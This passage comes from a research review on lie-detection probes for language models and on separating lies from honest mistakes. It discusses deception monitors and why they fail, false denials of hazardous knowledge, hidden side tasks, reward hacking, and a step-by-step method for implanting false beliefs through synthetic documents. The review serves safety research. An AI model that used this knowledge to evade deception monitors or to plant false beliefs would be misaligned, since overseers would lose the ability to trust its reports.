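After the repair, the detector no longer flagged fiction as dishonest but still flagged requested lies. Its reaction to invented answers weakened but did not disappear. This suggests that the detector had originally reacted in part to something invented answers share with fiction, although the new training set was also larger and in a different order, which may have contributed to the change.

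The improvement didn't carry over to code and reasoning. For example, the detector still fired on "do as i say". This fits earlier research that *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) summarizes, in which truthfulness probes transferred between similar tasks but failed on qualitatively different ones. Developers could add every kind of harmless text to the training data, but only if they can list the kinds in advance.

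### False alarms in later probes

Later probes have similar problems. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., Apollo Research, 2025) reports that a probe built for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fired on honest confessions of earlier deception. It also fired on another honest reply, for reasons the researchers could not easily explain.

The choice of training data changed which mistakes the probe made. A version trained on role-play scenarios could tell deceptive replies from honest ones, but not from ordinary chat. Another version read the activations after the researchers added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No". It could almost perfectly tell deceptive replies from ordinary chat. A low false-positive rate therefore means little unless we know which honest answers the researchers used to measure it.

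*Telling FIBS* reports a related problem with probes that read an AI agent's activations after a follow-up question. When the agent had carried out a long task, general questions led to false positives, so Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues asked specifically whether it had acted towards a hidden side task. The specific question helps when the person monitoring the agent knows what to look for.

A detector that relies on invention should also miss lies that involve no invention, such as falsely denying that you know something. *Beyond Liars' Bench* includes cases where a model says it doesn't know how to do something hazardous, although neutral questions show that it does. For a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, a logistic regression probe had AUROCs of 0.14 and 0.13 on these cases at the two depths tested, compared with 0.76 and 0.84 on a game in which the model tries to convince a user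 of something false about itself. A probe trained on cases from the same set as the denials reached about 0.95, so the denials can be detected from activations. We would expect an invention detector to fail this way, but other differences between the datasets could also have caused the failure.

### Probes aimed at one kind of deception

If a general honesty direction covers too much, a narrower one might do better. Natarajan and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with Gemma 2 9B. They took 16 types of deception from an existing taxonomy, including white lies, concealment and forgery, and had another model write a pair of honest and dishonest instructions for each. They trained a probe for each type on supplied statements of fact, much as Zou and colleagues did, but left out the last five tokens of each statement, so a probe might be trained on "The blue whale is the" without the rest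 of the sentence.

The baseline, which used a general instruction to be honest or deceptive, had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. The best single probe, selected using separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 targeted probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

The largest gain was on questions from the MASK benchmark about facts the model knows, where the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. The baseline had tended to score truthful answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, even if that means leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the baseline flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the baseline scores truthful answers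 as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained on instructions to state "the opposite or clearly contradictory fact" correctly scored the answer as honest.

The 0.797 is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the probes after seeing how they did on each dataset. Some of the gain would appear even if the 16 probes differed only by luck. To check this, they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, so the differences are partly real. When they generated new examples of each type of deception, the matching probe beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 types but ranked in the top three on only eight.

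Cooney and colleagues found no overall benefit when they used the more varied training data from this project on 31 models. The median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.84 to 0.81. One model improved from 0.84 to 0.92 and another fell from 0.95 to 0.82. Their test covered many kinds of prompted lie at once, so it doesn't rule out gains from matching a probe to a known type. Training a whole model as a lie detector doesn't obviously solve the problem either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that on cases unlike the training data, such detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to look for lies.

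The targeted-probe experiment included seven control probes trained on instructions about behaviour that isn't deceptive, including hallucination, ignorance, jokes and role-play. When Natarajan and colleagues grouped all the probes by how similarly they scored the test replies, the controls formed a separate group. The researchers take this as evidence that the deception probes detect something meaningful.

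This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the deception probes ignore hallucinations. The test replies came from deception datasets, and nobody had separated out the invented answers. Some of the "deceptive" instructions also ask for invention. The one for "pretense" tells the model to claim knowledge it doesn't have, and the one for "counterfeit" tells it to make up sources. A probe that worked as intended on these instructions would flag a model that knowingly invents an answer. Counterfeit, forgery and hoaxes all involve making things up, but their probes ended up in three different groups, so there was no sign of a single "invention" direction, though one may exist.

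### Plain wrong answers

None of these experiments measures how often a lie detector flags a sincere wrong answer. Invented answers are a poor substitute because the model's activations may signal that a term like "Grinmoss Potion" is unfamiliar, while a misconception the model has learned may produce no such signal.

The closest test is in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which evaluates probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For each question, the researchers paired the correct answer with an incorrect one and labelled the incorrect one "dishonest". But they supplied the answers themselves, and the label doesn't depend on what the model believes. If a probe flags a misconception, the model may know better, or the probe may be responding to something else about the sentence. The test counts the flag as a success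 either way, so its results don't distinguish the two cases.

Zou and colleagues used the same questions to argue that models often know the right answer when they give a wrong one. The answer to which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave the highest probability was right 29.9% of the time, while the answer chosen with a truth direction was right up to 69.8% of the time. They concluded that many of the model's wrong answers were dishonest. The truth direction was also wrong on roughly 30% of the questions. Some of these may be honest mistakes, and an honesty direction should be tested on those.

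In one small result from the 2024 audit, Phi-3's detector rarely flagged answers to reasoning questions, even when the reasoning was wrong. A lie detector should ignore honest mistakes, but this one flagged almost nothing except requested lies, and the researcher didn't count the wrong answers.

### Why the flag rate for mistakes matters

Lies are probably much rarer than mistakes in ordinary use, so a detector that reacts to both will mostly flag mistakes. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 10 are lies and 600 are honest mistakes. These numbers and the flag rates below are made up.

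| Type of answer | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Honest mistakes | 600 | 60% | 360 |
| Correct, honest answers | 9,390 | 1% | 94 |

The detector produces about 463 flags, of which 9 (about 2%) are lies. If it flagged only 1% of the mistakes, mistakes would account for 6 flags instead of 360. The total would fall to about 109, and about 8% of the flags would be lies.

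Flagging fewer correct answers is not enough if the detector still flags most mistakes. If it flagged 0.1% of correct answers and 60% of mistakes, only 2.4% of the flagged answers would be lies. If it flagged 1% of mistakes instead, 37% would be lies. Testing the detector only on lies and correct answers would give the same AUROC in both cases.

Catching 90% of lies is also optimistic. The probe in *AgentDecept* caught 18.9%. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of everything else would catch about two of the ten lies and raise roughly 100 false alarms.

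### Is a detector of unreliable answers good enough?

Whether it matters that the detector isn't specific to lying depends on what the detector is for. In the first version of the example, about 369 of the 463 flagged answers are lies or mistakes. Someone who just wants to know which answers to double-check would be right to check 80% of the flagged ones, and wouldn't much care whether the model was lying or mistaken. This is a good reply to the objection about specificity, as long as the detector doesn't also fire on correct code and the word "No".

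Cooney and colleagues make a similar point about safety. They describe a "weak hope" that lie detectors can be one of many auditing tools even if they detect something merely correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. One argument for settling for this is that we ultimately want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. A model could also have a bad goal without being aware of it, in which case even a perfect lie detector would not flag its denial.

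Their "strong hope" is that detectors can support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that it doesn't believe it has a certain goal. A detector of unreliable answers isn't enough for this. Suppose an auditor knows that a model's answer about itself is false, and thinks a lie and a mistake are equally likely. If the detector flags 90% of lies and 60% of mistakes, a flag multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability of a lie from 50% to 60%. If it flags 90% of lies but only 1% of mistakes, the odds become 90 to 1, which is a probability of about 99%.

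Mistakes of this sort happen in audits. Cooney and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B model 22 yes-or-no questions about its objectives and training. It gave false confessions in four of its answers, including that it had a hidden objective.

The distinction also matters if developers train a model to avoid setting off the detector. The number of flags could fall because the model lies less, but also because it guesses less or says "No" less often. If mistakes make up most of the flags, as in the example, the number could fall by three-quarters while the model lies as often as before.

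## Recalling a fact versus stating a true one

An honesty detector that reacts when a model makes something up, as the one for Mistral-7B seemed to, will miss a false answer if the model produces it the same way it produces a fact. Whether this happens depends on how models recall facts.

### How a model recalls a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J. It used about 1,200 prompts for each model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. In this example, the subject is Beats Music and the attribute the model has to supply is "Apple".

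Each layer of these models has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP part (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's activation separately. Recall typically has three steps:

1. **Early layers enrich the subject.** The activation at the subject's last token comes to carry many facts about the subject. When Geva and colleagues converted this activation for "Iron Man" into the words closest to it, they got "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark", among others. In GPT-2, switching off early MLP parts removed about 88% of such related words, while switching off attention removed less than 30%.
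2. **Attention carries the information to the last position**, where the model will write the next word. Information about the relation (ownership, in the example) arrives first and information about the subject arrives later. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.
3. **Upper layers extract the attribute.** For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2, the output of the attention part in at least one layer pointed most strongly to the word the model went on to write.

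In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that early attention layers contribute more to factual recall than early MLP layers in models based on Qwen. In GPT and Llama models, the early MLP layers contribute more, as earlier work had found.

None of these steps depends on whether the attribute is true, so if a model has learned a false association, the same steps could produce a false answer.

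### False answers with and without an association

Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" may follow that association and write "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this as an example of an associated hallucination. If a model has learned nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston and writes that she was born in Portland, that is an unassociated hallucination.

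To find both kinds in real output, Cheang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. (There were no questions about birthplaces, so the Obama example is only an illustration.) For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and compared the model's probabilities for the next word before and after. A large change means that the answer depended on the name. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

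JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, M is the average of the two, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P·log(P/M) over all possible next words. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if P and Q have no words in common. If a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 80% and "Boston" 20%, and blocking the name reverses them, the divergence is 0.28. If "Chicago" instead falls from 30% to 20% and "Boston" rises from 70% to 80%, it is 0.01.

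Cheang and colleagues counted a wrong answer as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers. This cut-off is strict, because some correct answers must also fall below it, so some of the "unassociated" errors probably involve weaker associations.

| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
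| Mistral-7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but the share was higher for famous people. For people with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, 14% of Llama's answers were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated, so about 30% of the errors were associated. For people with the least-viewed pages, the figures were 1% and 94%.

Inside the model, associated hallucinations looked much like correct answers. Cheang and colleagues found that corrupting the activations at either the subject or the last token affected associated hallucinations about as much as correct answers, and unassociated hallucinations much less. This test avoids the circularity of using attention as evidence, since the labels came from blocking attention. At layer 25 of Llama, the last-token activations of unassociated hallucinations formed a distinct cluster,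 while those of associated hallucinations overlapped with correct answers. On a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, correct answers scored 0.40 against unassociated hallucinations and 0.002 against associated ones.

### Detecting the two kinds

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several detectors could tell each kind of hallucination from correct answers. They trained the probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations of the kind in question, and tested on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROCs:

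| What the detector reads | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

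The probes did badly on associated hallucinations even though their training data included them, so unfamiliar data can't explain the result. An AUROC of 0.69 is still better than guessing, so the activations contain some information about which recalled answers are false. A probe that used more than the final layer at the last token might detect more of it.

The truth directions of Bürger and colleagues classified simple statements with 94% accuracy, and the difference from these results probably comes from the false statements each study used. Most of the false statements in the study by Bürger and colleagues were supplied by the researchers, and a model would reject many of them. Every false answer in the study by Cheang and colleagues was the model's own first choice, which leaves out the falsehoods that are easiest to recognize.

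The same problem appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions. They trained it to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. This was close to the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. When they instead trained it to refuse questions that had led to associated hallucinations, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

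A detector that measures recall will therefore tend to pass a confident misconception and flag a guess, even a correct one. Neither result is evidence about lying, because nobody gave these models a reason to lie. Such a detector could either pass or flag a lie. A model that knows Obama was born in Honolulu could lie by writing "Chicago", which it strongly associates with him, or by making up a town.

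### Wrong answers when the model has the right one

An associated hallucination isn't necessarily an honest mistake. Blocking attention shows that the answer depended on the subject, but it doesn't show whether the model also had the right answer stored.

Simhi and colleagues designed a test for this in 2024. They asked a model each trivia question six times, after showing it three example questions with answers. If all six answers were right, they counted the model as knowing the answer, and if none were, they counted it as not knowing. They left out the small share of questions in between. Then they asked the known questions again with a different prompt and looked for wrong answers.

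With every prompt tested, the three models got some questions wrong whose answers they knew. The error rate ranged from 4% to 24% and was highest when the prompt contained other questions with false answers. Even when the prompt told the model to be accurate, the rate was between 4% and 12%. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had answered "polar bear" when asked for the national animal of Greenland, but after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" it answered "Arctic fox".

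The instruction may not have caused the change, because the second prompt also had one example question instead of three, and a model might answer less reliably with fewer examples. Either way, the model gave a wrong answer to a question it had just answered correctly six times.

Two further results support the split between ignorance and error despite knowledge. Adding a request for factual and precise answers corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors despite knowledge, depending on the model and prompt, but at most 3.2% of the errors from ignorance. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) instead steered the models by adding a direction to their activations as they answered. The direction was the difference between the average activations for correct and wrong answers. Steering can't supply a fact that a model never learned, so it should mainly help where the fact is stored. On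 one set of trivia questions, it corrected 13–21% of errors despite knowledge and 5–7% of errors from ignorance. This is good evidence that the two groups differ, although steering left most of the errors in both uncorrected.

Activations also carry some information about the difference. In the 2024 experiments, a linear classifier sorted answers into correct ones, errors despite knowledge, and errors from ignorance. Its accuracy was about 50% for most prompts and 60–70% for the prompt containing false answers, compared with 33% for guessing. That is too low for an auditor to rely on when classifying a single answer.

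A model can make these errors while certain of its answer, so a detector of uncertainty would miss some of them. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured the model's certainty, for example as the probability of the first word of its answer. They chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from wrong ones, and found that 10–40% of the errors despite knowledge were above it. Some of these confident errors recurred when the prompt changed. For Llama on one dataset, the sets of confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 27%, while random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4%.

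### Is an error despite knowledge a lie?

*HACK* calls these errors "dishonest" because the answer doesn't match the model's internal knowledge. Pacchiardi and colleagues define a lie as a wrong answer to a question whose right answer the model knows, so by their definition these errors would count as lies.

But to lie knowingly, the model must believe that its answer is false when it gives it, and having the right answer stored somewhere isn't enough. Someone who accidentally calls a friend by the wrong name isn't lying, even though they know the right name and would give it if asked again. The model that wrote "Arctic fox" may have failed to retrieve "polar bear" in the same way.

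One of the prompts gives the model something like a reason to answer wrongly. It describes two students, Alice and Bob, says that Alice is smarter, and has Bob answer questions on a test he only needs to pass. A model playing Bob might get some answers wrong on purpose. If this were the main cause of the errors, the error rate should be much higher with this prompt than with an instruction to be accurate. For Gemma-2-9B on one dataset, the rate was 4.2% with the Bob prompt and 4.0% with the instruction to be accurate.

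The confident errors don't show whether the model was lying either. A model may give a false word a high probability because it is lying or because the new prompt has triggered a different association. A sign that the model represented "Arctic fox" as false while writing it would be evidence of lying, but the experiments didn't test for this, so the safer description is a failure of recall.

If researchers building a lie detector label every wrong answer to a known question as a lie, their training data will include failures of recall, and the detector may learn to recognize those. Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring how often the model gets the same questions wrong without any pressure to lie. If it answers 30% of known questions wrong under pressure and 10% wrong without it, up to a third of the apparent lies could be ordinary errors.

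### Falsehoods learned by imitation

Zou and colleagues argued that many wrong answers are dishonest. Their evidence came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the questions to elicit what they call imitative falsehoods, false answers that are likely because the training text contains many like them. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. By contrast, when GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812, the error came from failing to learn multiplication rather than from imitating the training text.

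If imitation is the cause, models that are better at predicting text should do worse. Lin and colleagues found this pattern in the models of the time. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. While writing part of the set, they dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so some questions may be hard for other reasons, such as unusual wording.

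An imitative falsehood may or may not be an honest mistake. The model may have learned that smashing a mirror brings bad luck, or only that people often write this. Lin and colleagues noted that, given the state of research on model internals, it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model "knows" an answer.

### Does a better truth signal show dishonesty?

Zou and colleagues thought they could tell a model's lies from its honest mistakes, because the truth direction in the largest Llama 2 chat model picked the right answer far more often than the model's own probabilities did. This gap shows dishonesty only if the model asserts the answer with the highest probability and believes the answer picked by the truth direction.

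The first of these assumptions is weak. Zou and colleagues gave the model a list of answers instead of having it write one, and scored each by its log probability, which depends on wording and length as well as content. Suppose a true answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and a false one has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.4. The true answer's total probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the false one's is 0.4⁵, or about 0.010. The false answer is about ten times as probable, although each of its tokens is less likely. A familiar saying about bad luck has a further advantage over a careful denial because its wording is more predictable.

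Another result from the same experiment suggests that the model wasn't hiding much. Zou and colleagues also asked it to rate how truthful each answer was, using one of seven phrases:

| Llama 2 chat model | Highest probability | Asked to rate the answers | Truth direction (best of three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 32.2% | 58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 69.8% |

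Asking the largest model to rate how true each answer was closed almost three-quarters of the gap. A model that rates the true answer highest when asked about truth is not concealing it. Its probabilities reflect which text is likely to come next, while its ratings reflect which text it judges to be true.

Zou and colleagues take the widening gap between the first two columns as a sign that larger models may be less honest. It could also mean that larger models are better at judging truth, while the probability score still reflects common phrases. The 7-billion-parameter model's ratings were hardly better than its probabilities, but its truth direction was much better than both. Either the model had information it didn't use, or the truth direction was picking up something the model had never turned into a judgement.

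Changing the activations to make the model more honest raised its TruthfulQA score by up to 18.1 percentage points, which is their best evidence that the information can affect the model's choices. This shows that the model can give more weight to the true answers, but not that it had been knowingly rejecting them. The steering in *HACK* also corrected wrong answers, and those errors may have been simple failures of recall.

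A stronger test would have the model answer in its own words and then check whether it consistently judges that answer false. If it does, even without pressure or a change of topic, lying becomes a more plausible explanation.

### Information a model has but doesn't use

A probe can find information in a model's activations that has little effect on what the model writes. This is a more general problem for the second assumption, that an answer readable from the activations is what the model believes.

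In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of whom needed urgent attention. The model's replies flagged only 65 of the 144 (45%), but a linear probe on its activations separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They describe this as a gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers searched the replies for keywords, so a reply that described the danger in other words would count as a miss. The probe may also have been telling the sources of the cases apart instead of judging their urgency. A physician invented 132 of the 144 urgent cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished these two sources would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Since the symptoms are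 in the prompt, the probe could also be combining them into a judgement that the model never made.

Basu and colleagues also tried to make the model use the information. They steered it along a direction that separated caught cases from missed ones. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 cases it had caught. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into simpler features, and found 3,695 features associated with urgent cases. Raising the 20 most relevant ones corrected no misses. The model may not have been relying on those features, even though they predicted the right answer.

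The fact that a probe could have done better than Qwen does not mean Qwen was lying to these patients. Likewise, on TruthfulQA, the truth direction may reflect an answer that played no part in the model's choice.

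## False statements a model has been taught to believe

TruthfulQA is a poor test of whether a lie detector flags honest mistakes, because nobody knows which of its misconceptions a model holds. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by making up a false statement and training the model on text that treats it as fact. They then know the statement is false and have reason to think the model believes it. If a detector flags the model for repeating the statement, the detector is probably reacting to something other than a lie.

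Training a model to make a false statement doesn't guarantee that the model believes it, so the training has to come with checks on belief. Cooney and colleagues note that a model trained to say the sky is green might come to believe it, might lie while still believing otherwise, or might learn the sentence as a reflex. *Telling FIBS* accepts training as evidence of belief only if the model predicts the training text well and couldn't do so without taking the statement to be true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that working out what a specially trained model believes is about as hard as it is for any other model.

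### Training on invented documents

The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on thousands of machine-written documents that take the false claim for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to teach Llama 3.3 70B, among other things, that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. (The usual temperature is 350°F.) The steps are:

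1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake world, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
2. Have a language model list types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, then come up with specific documents of each type, write them and revise them. This gives 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
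3. Put the same tag at the start of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without this step, the model tends to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.
4. Train the model to predict the text of the documents, but not the tag, token by token.

The documents need to be varied. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked the model about the claim directly, but much worse when the claim was only indirectly relevant.

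The documents used to teach a model a false claim don't need to be convincing. Slocum and colleagues opened every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, and the model still came to believe all but the most implausible claims. It did not come to believe a claim when they trained it on chats in which an instruction told it to pretend the claim was true. When they removed the instruction, the model went back to the truth. So a model can be trained to repeat a false claim without coming to believe it.

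Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims of four kinds:

- **Egregious:** the claim contradicts basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.
- **Subtle:** the claim is technical and sounds plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane.
- **Before the knowledge cutoff:** the claim is about a recent event that the training data covers, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022.
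- **After the knowledge cutoff:** the claim is about an event too recent for the training data, so the model has learned nothing that contradicts it.

The cake claim counts as egregious. It is easy to explain, but it isn't typical of the beliefs that this method implants most securely.

### Three marks of belief

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how much an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training, and they look for three signs of it.

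**Generality** means the model uses the claim even when nobody has mentioned it. A model that believes the 450°F claim should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and should assume hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on synthetic documents often applied claims in this way. Slocum and colleagues also tried overwriting individual associations directly in the model's weights, which often changed one consequence of a claim but not the others.

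**Robustness** means that the claim survives scrutiny. In 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, it still said the amendment had passed. Longer reasoning also did little to correct false beliefs. In one transcript, a Qwen model acknowledged that the common advice is to bake at 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

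Belief in egregiously false claims was more fragile. The model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could also identify the law as an error when asked to criticize a text, so it is unclear what the model believes about gravity.

**Internal representation** means that the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for true statements it has learned. Truth probes measure this resemblance. Generality and robustness provide evidence of belief that doesn't come from a probe. Without that evidence, using implanted beliefs to show that probes track belief would be circular.

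### What the standard truth probe detects

Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on layer 35 of each altered Llama 3.3 70B model, using 200 true and false statements about unrelated things, such as whether a text about a Colombian airline is about a company or a plant. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions on the implanted subject, once with the real answer filled in and once with the implanted answer, and read the activations at the final token.

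A question counted as a success for the implant only if the probe labelled the implanted answer true and the correct answer false. A probe that labelled each answer at random would do this at most a quarter of the time. The success rate was high for most claims, and the exceptions were among the egregious ones.

This is good evidence that truth probes follow belief. Training the model doesn't change what happened in Kansas, so if the probe's labels for the two results swap after training, they must depend on something in the model. A detector that flags whatever the truth probe labels false would therefore not flag the model's honest mistake. It would flag the model for saying that the amendment failed. That statement is true, but it would be a lie from a model convinced that the amendment passed, like the prisoner's lie in Sartre's story.

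Another possibility is that training on falsehoods disrupts how the model represents truth in general. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used truth probes to follow implanted beliefs in smaller models. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the probe's labels shifted on related claims, as they should, but also on control claims that should have stayed the same. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the labels on control claims were more stable, though the change didn't always spread to related claims. Slocum and colleagues checked that their probe still worked on other sets of simple true and false statements, so a general disruption is unlikely to explain their result.

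The probe was less reliable on ordinary chat replies, where it also labelled many of the false claims as true when applied to the original model, which hadn't learned them. Lie detectors mostly have to work on chat replies, so the multiple-choice result may overstate how well the method would work in practice.

### A stricter probe

A standard probe could classify an implanted false claim as true while the model's activations still carry some other sign that it is false. To look for such a sign, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single Llama 3.1 8B model, and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained probes on layer 15 to separate true statements from false ones, this time labelling the implanted falsehoods as false. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one.

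The true implants are there to keep the probe from succeeding just by recognizing anything the model had learned from synthetic documents.

The stricter probe picked out most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all the events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five before it.

One explanation is that the model retains its older knowledge. A model that has learned about methane-absorbing concrete also knows some chemistry that doesn't fit, and the probe may detect the conflict. An event after the cutoff doesn't conflict with anything the model knows. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) report a result that fits this explanation. They trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models spoke well of it afterwards, but when they learned to do it, they still became badly behaved in general, much as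 if they still associated it with misconduct. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on synthetic documents adds new associations predictably but does not easily override old ones.

If this explanation is right, some honest mistakes will be easier to detect than others. A misconception that conflicts with much of what the model has learned might be detectable in its activations, while a wrong date for an obscure battle wouldn't be.

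The other explanation is that the probe detects the style of the documents. Slocum and colleagues split a similar probe's direction into simpler features. Some responded to false statements, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to things being normal. The synthetic documents also used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, and documents about an implausible claim may well use more of them. To save computing power, the researchers had left out the ordinary web pages, which help to reduce such traces. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists easily readable traces in a model's activations among the method's known limitations. So, as Slocum and colleagues point out, a probe's ability to separate an implanted claim from the truth doesn't show that the model disbelieves the claim.

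Either way, the stricter probe succeeds by flagging statements that the model may sincerely believe, which a lie detector should not flag.

### Why prompting also flips the probe

Slocum and colleagues also tried to implant the claims with a prompt alone. They had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (text that the model reads before the conversation starts) and used the most effective one. This prompt also flipped the standard probe's output for most claims that weren't egregious.

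But the prompted beliefs were shallow. When the researchers told the prompted model that it had learned something false about Kansas, it answered correctly that voters had rejected the amendment, so it had retained the right answer. This complicates the argument that truth probes follow belief, because the probe was labelling as true a claim the model would drop when challenged.

The prompt may have changed the model's belief for a while. Smith and colleagues found that when they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to persuade it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They suggest that some prompts change what a model believes instead of making it lie. If the Kansas prompt did this, the model was sincere until someone gave it a reason to reconsider.

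Some evidence from Slocum and colleagues fits this. When they reran the truth probe with a prompt in which they told the model to scrutinize its beliefs, the share of flipped labels fell, and it fell further for prompted claims than for trained ones. So the probe seems to track what the model treats as true at the time, which may differ from what it would say after a challenge.

The probe may only be detecting the expected answer. It reads the activation at the final letter of a multiple-choice reply, which may largely reflect whether the model would have chosen that letter. A persuasive prompt changes the model's choice whether or not it changes a belief. Role-play could have the same effect if the probe tracks what is true within the story.

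Prompting the model to pretend would help separate these explanations. Slocum and colleagues tried this and looked at the model's answers. The pretending model gave the false answer to ordinary questions, but often dropped it when told to examine its reasoning or when a wrong answer would cause real harm. When harm was at stake, the trained model was much more likely to stick to false claims that were subtle or about past events. It would be useful to test whether pretending also flips the truth probe. If it does, a model could knowingly say something false while the probe labels it true.

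Truth probes can still label honest mistakes "true", because their labels change when the model's belief changes. But given the prompting result, the labels can apparently also change when the belief doesn't, or when it changes only briefly, so a "true" label doesn't prove that the model is sincere.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

Implanting beliefs one at a time is slow because each new set of claims needs its own training run. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false facts, put the matching fact in the tag before each document, and trained Qwen3-8B to predict the document. At test time, the tag contained a fact the model had never seen.

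An answer counted as belief only if it acted on the fact and neither the answer nor the model's reasoning mentioned the tag or the prompt. Answers with phrases like "the provided facts say" did not count. On simple questions, the belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model was easier to argue out of its beliefs than models trained on a single claim.

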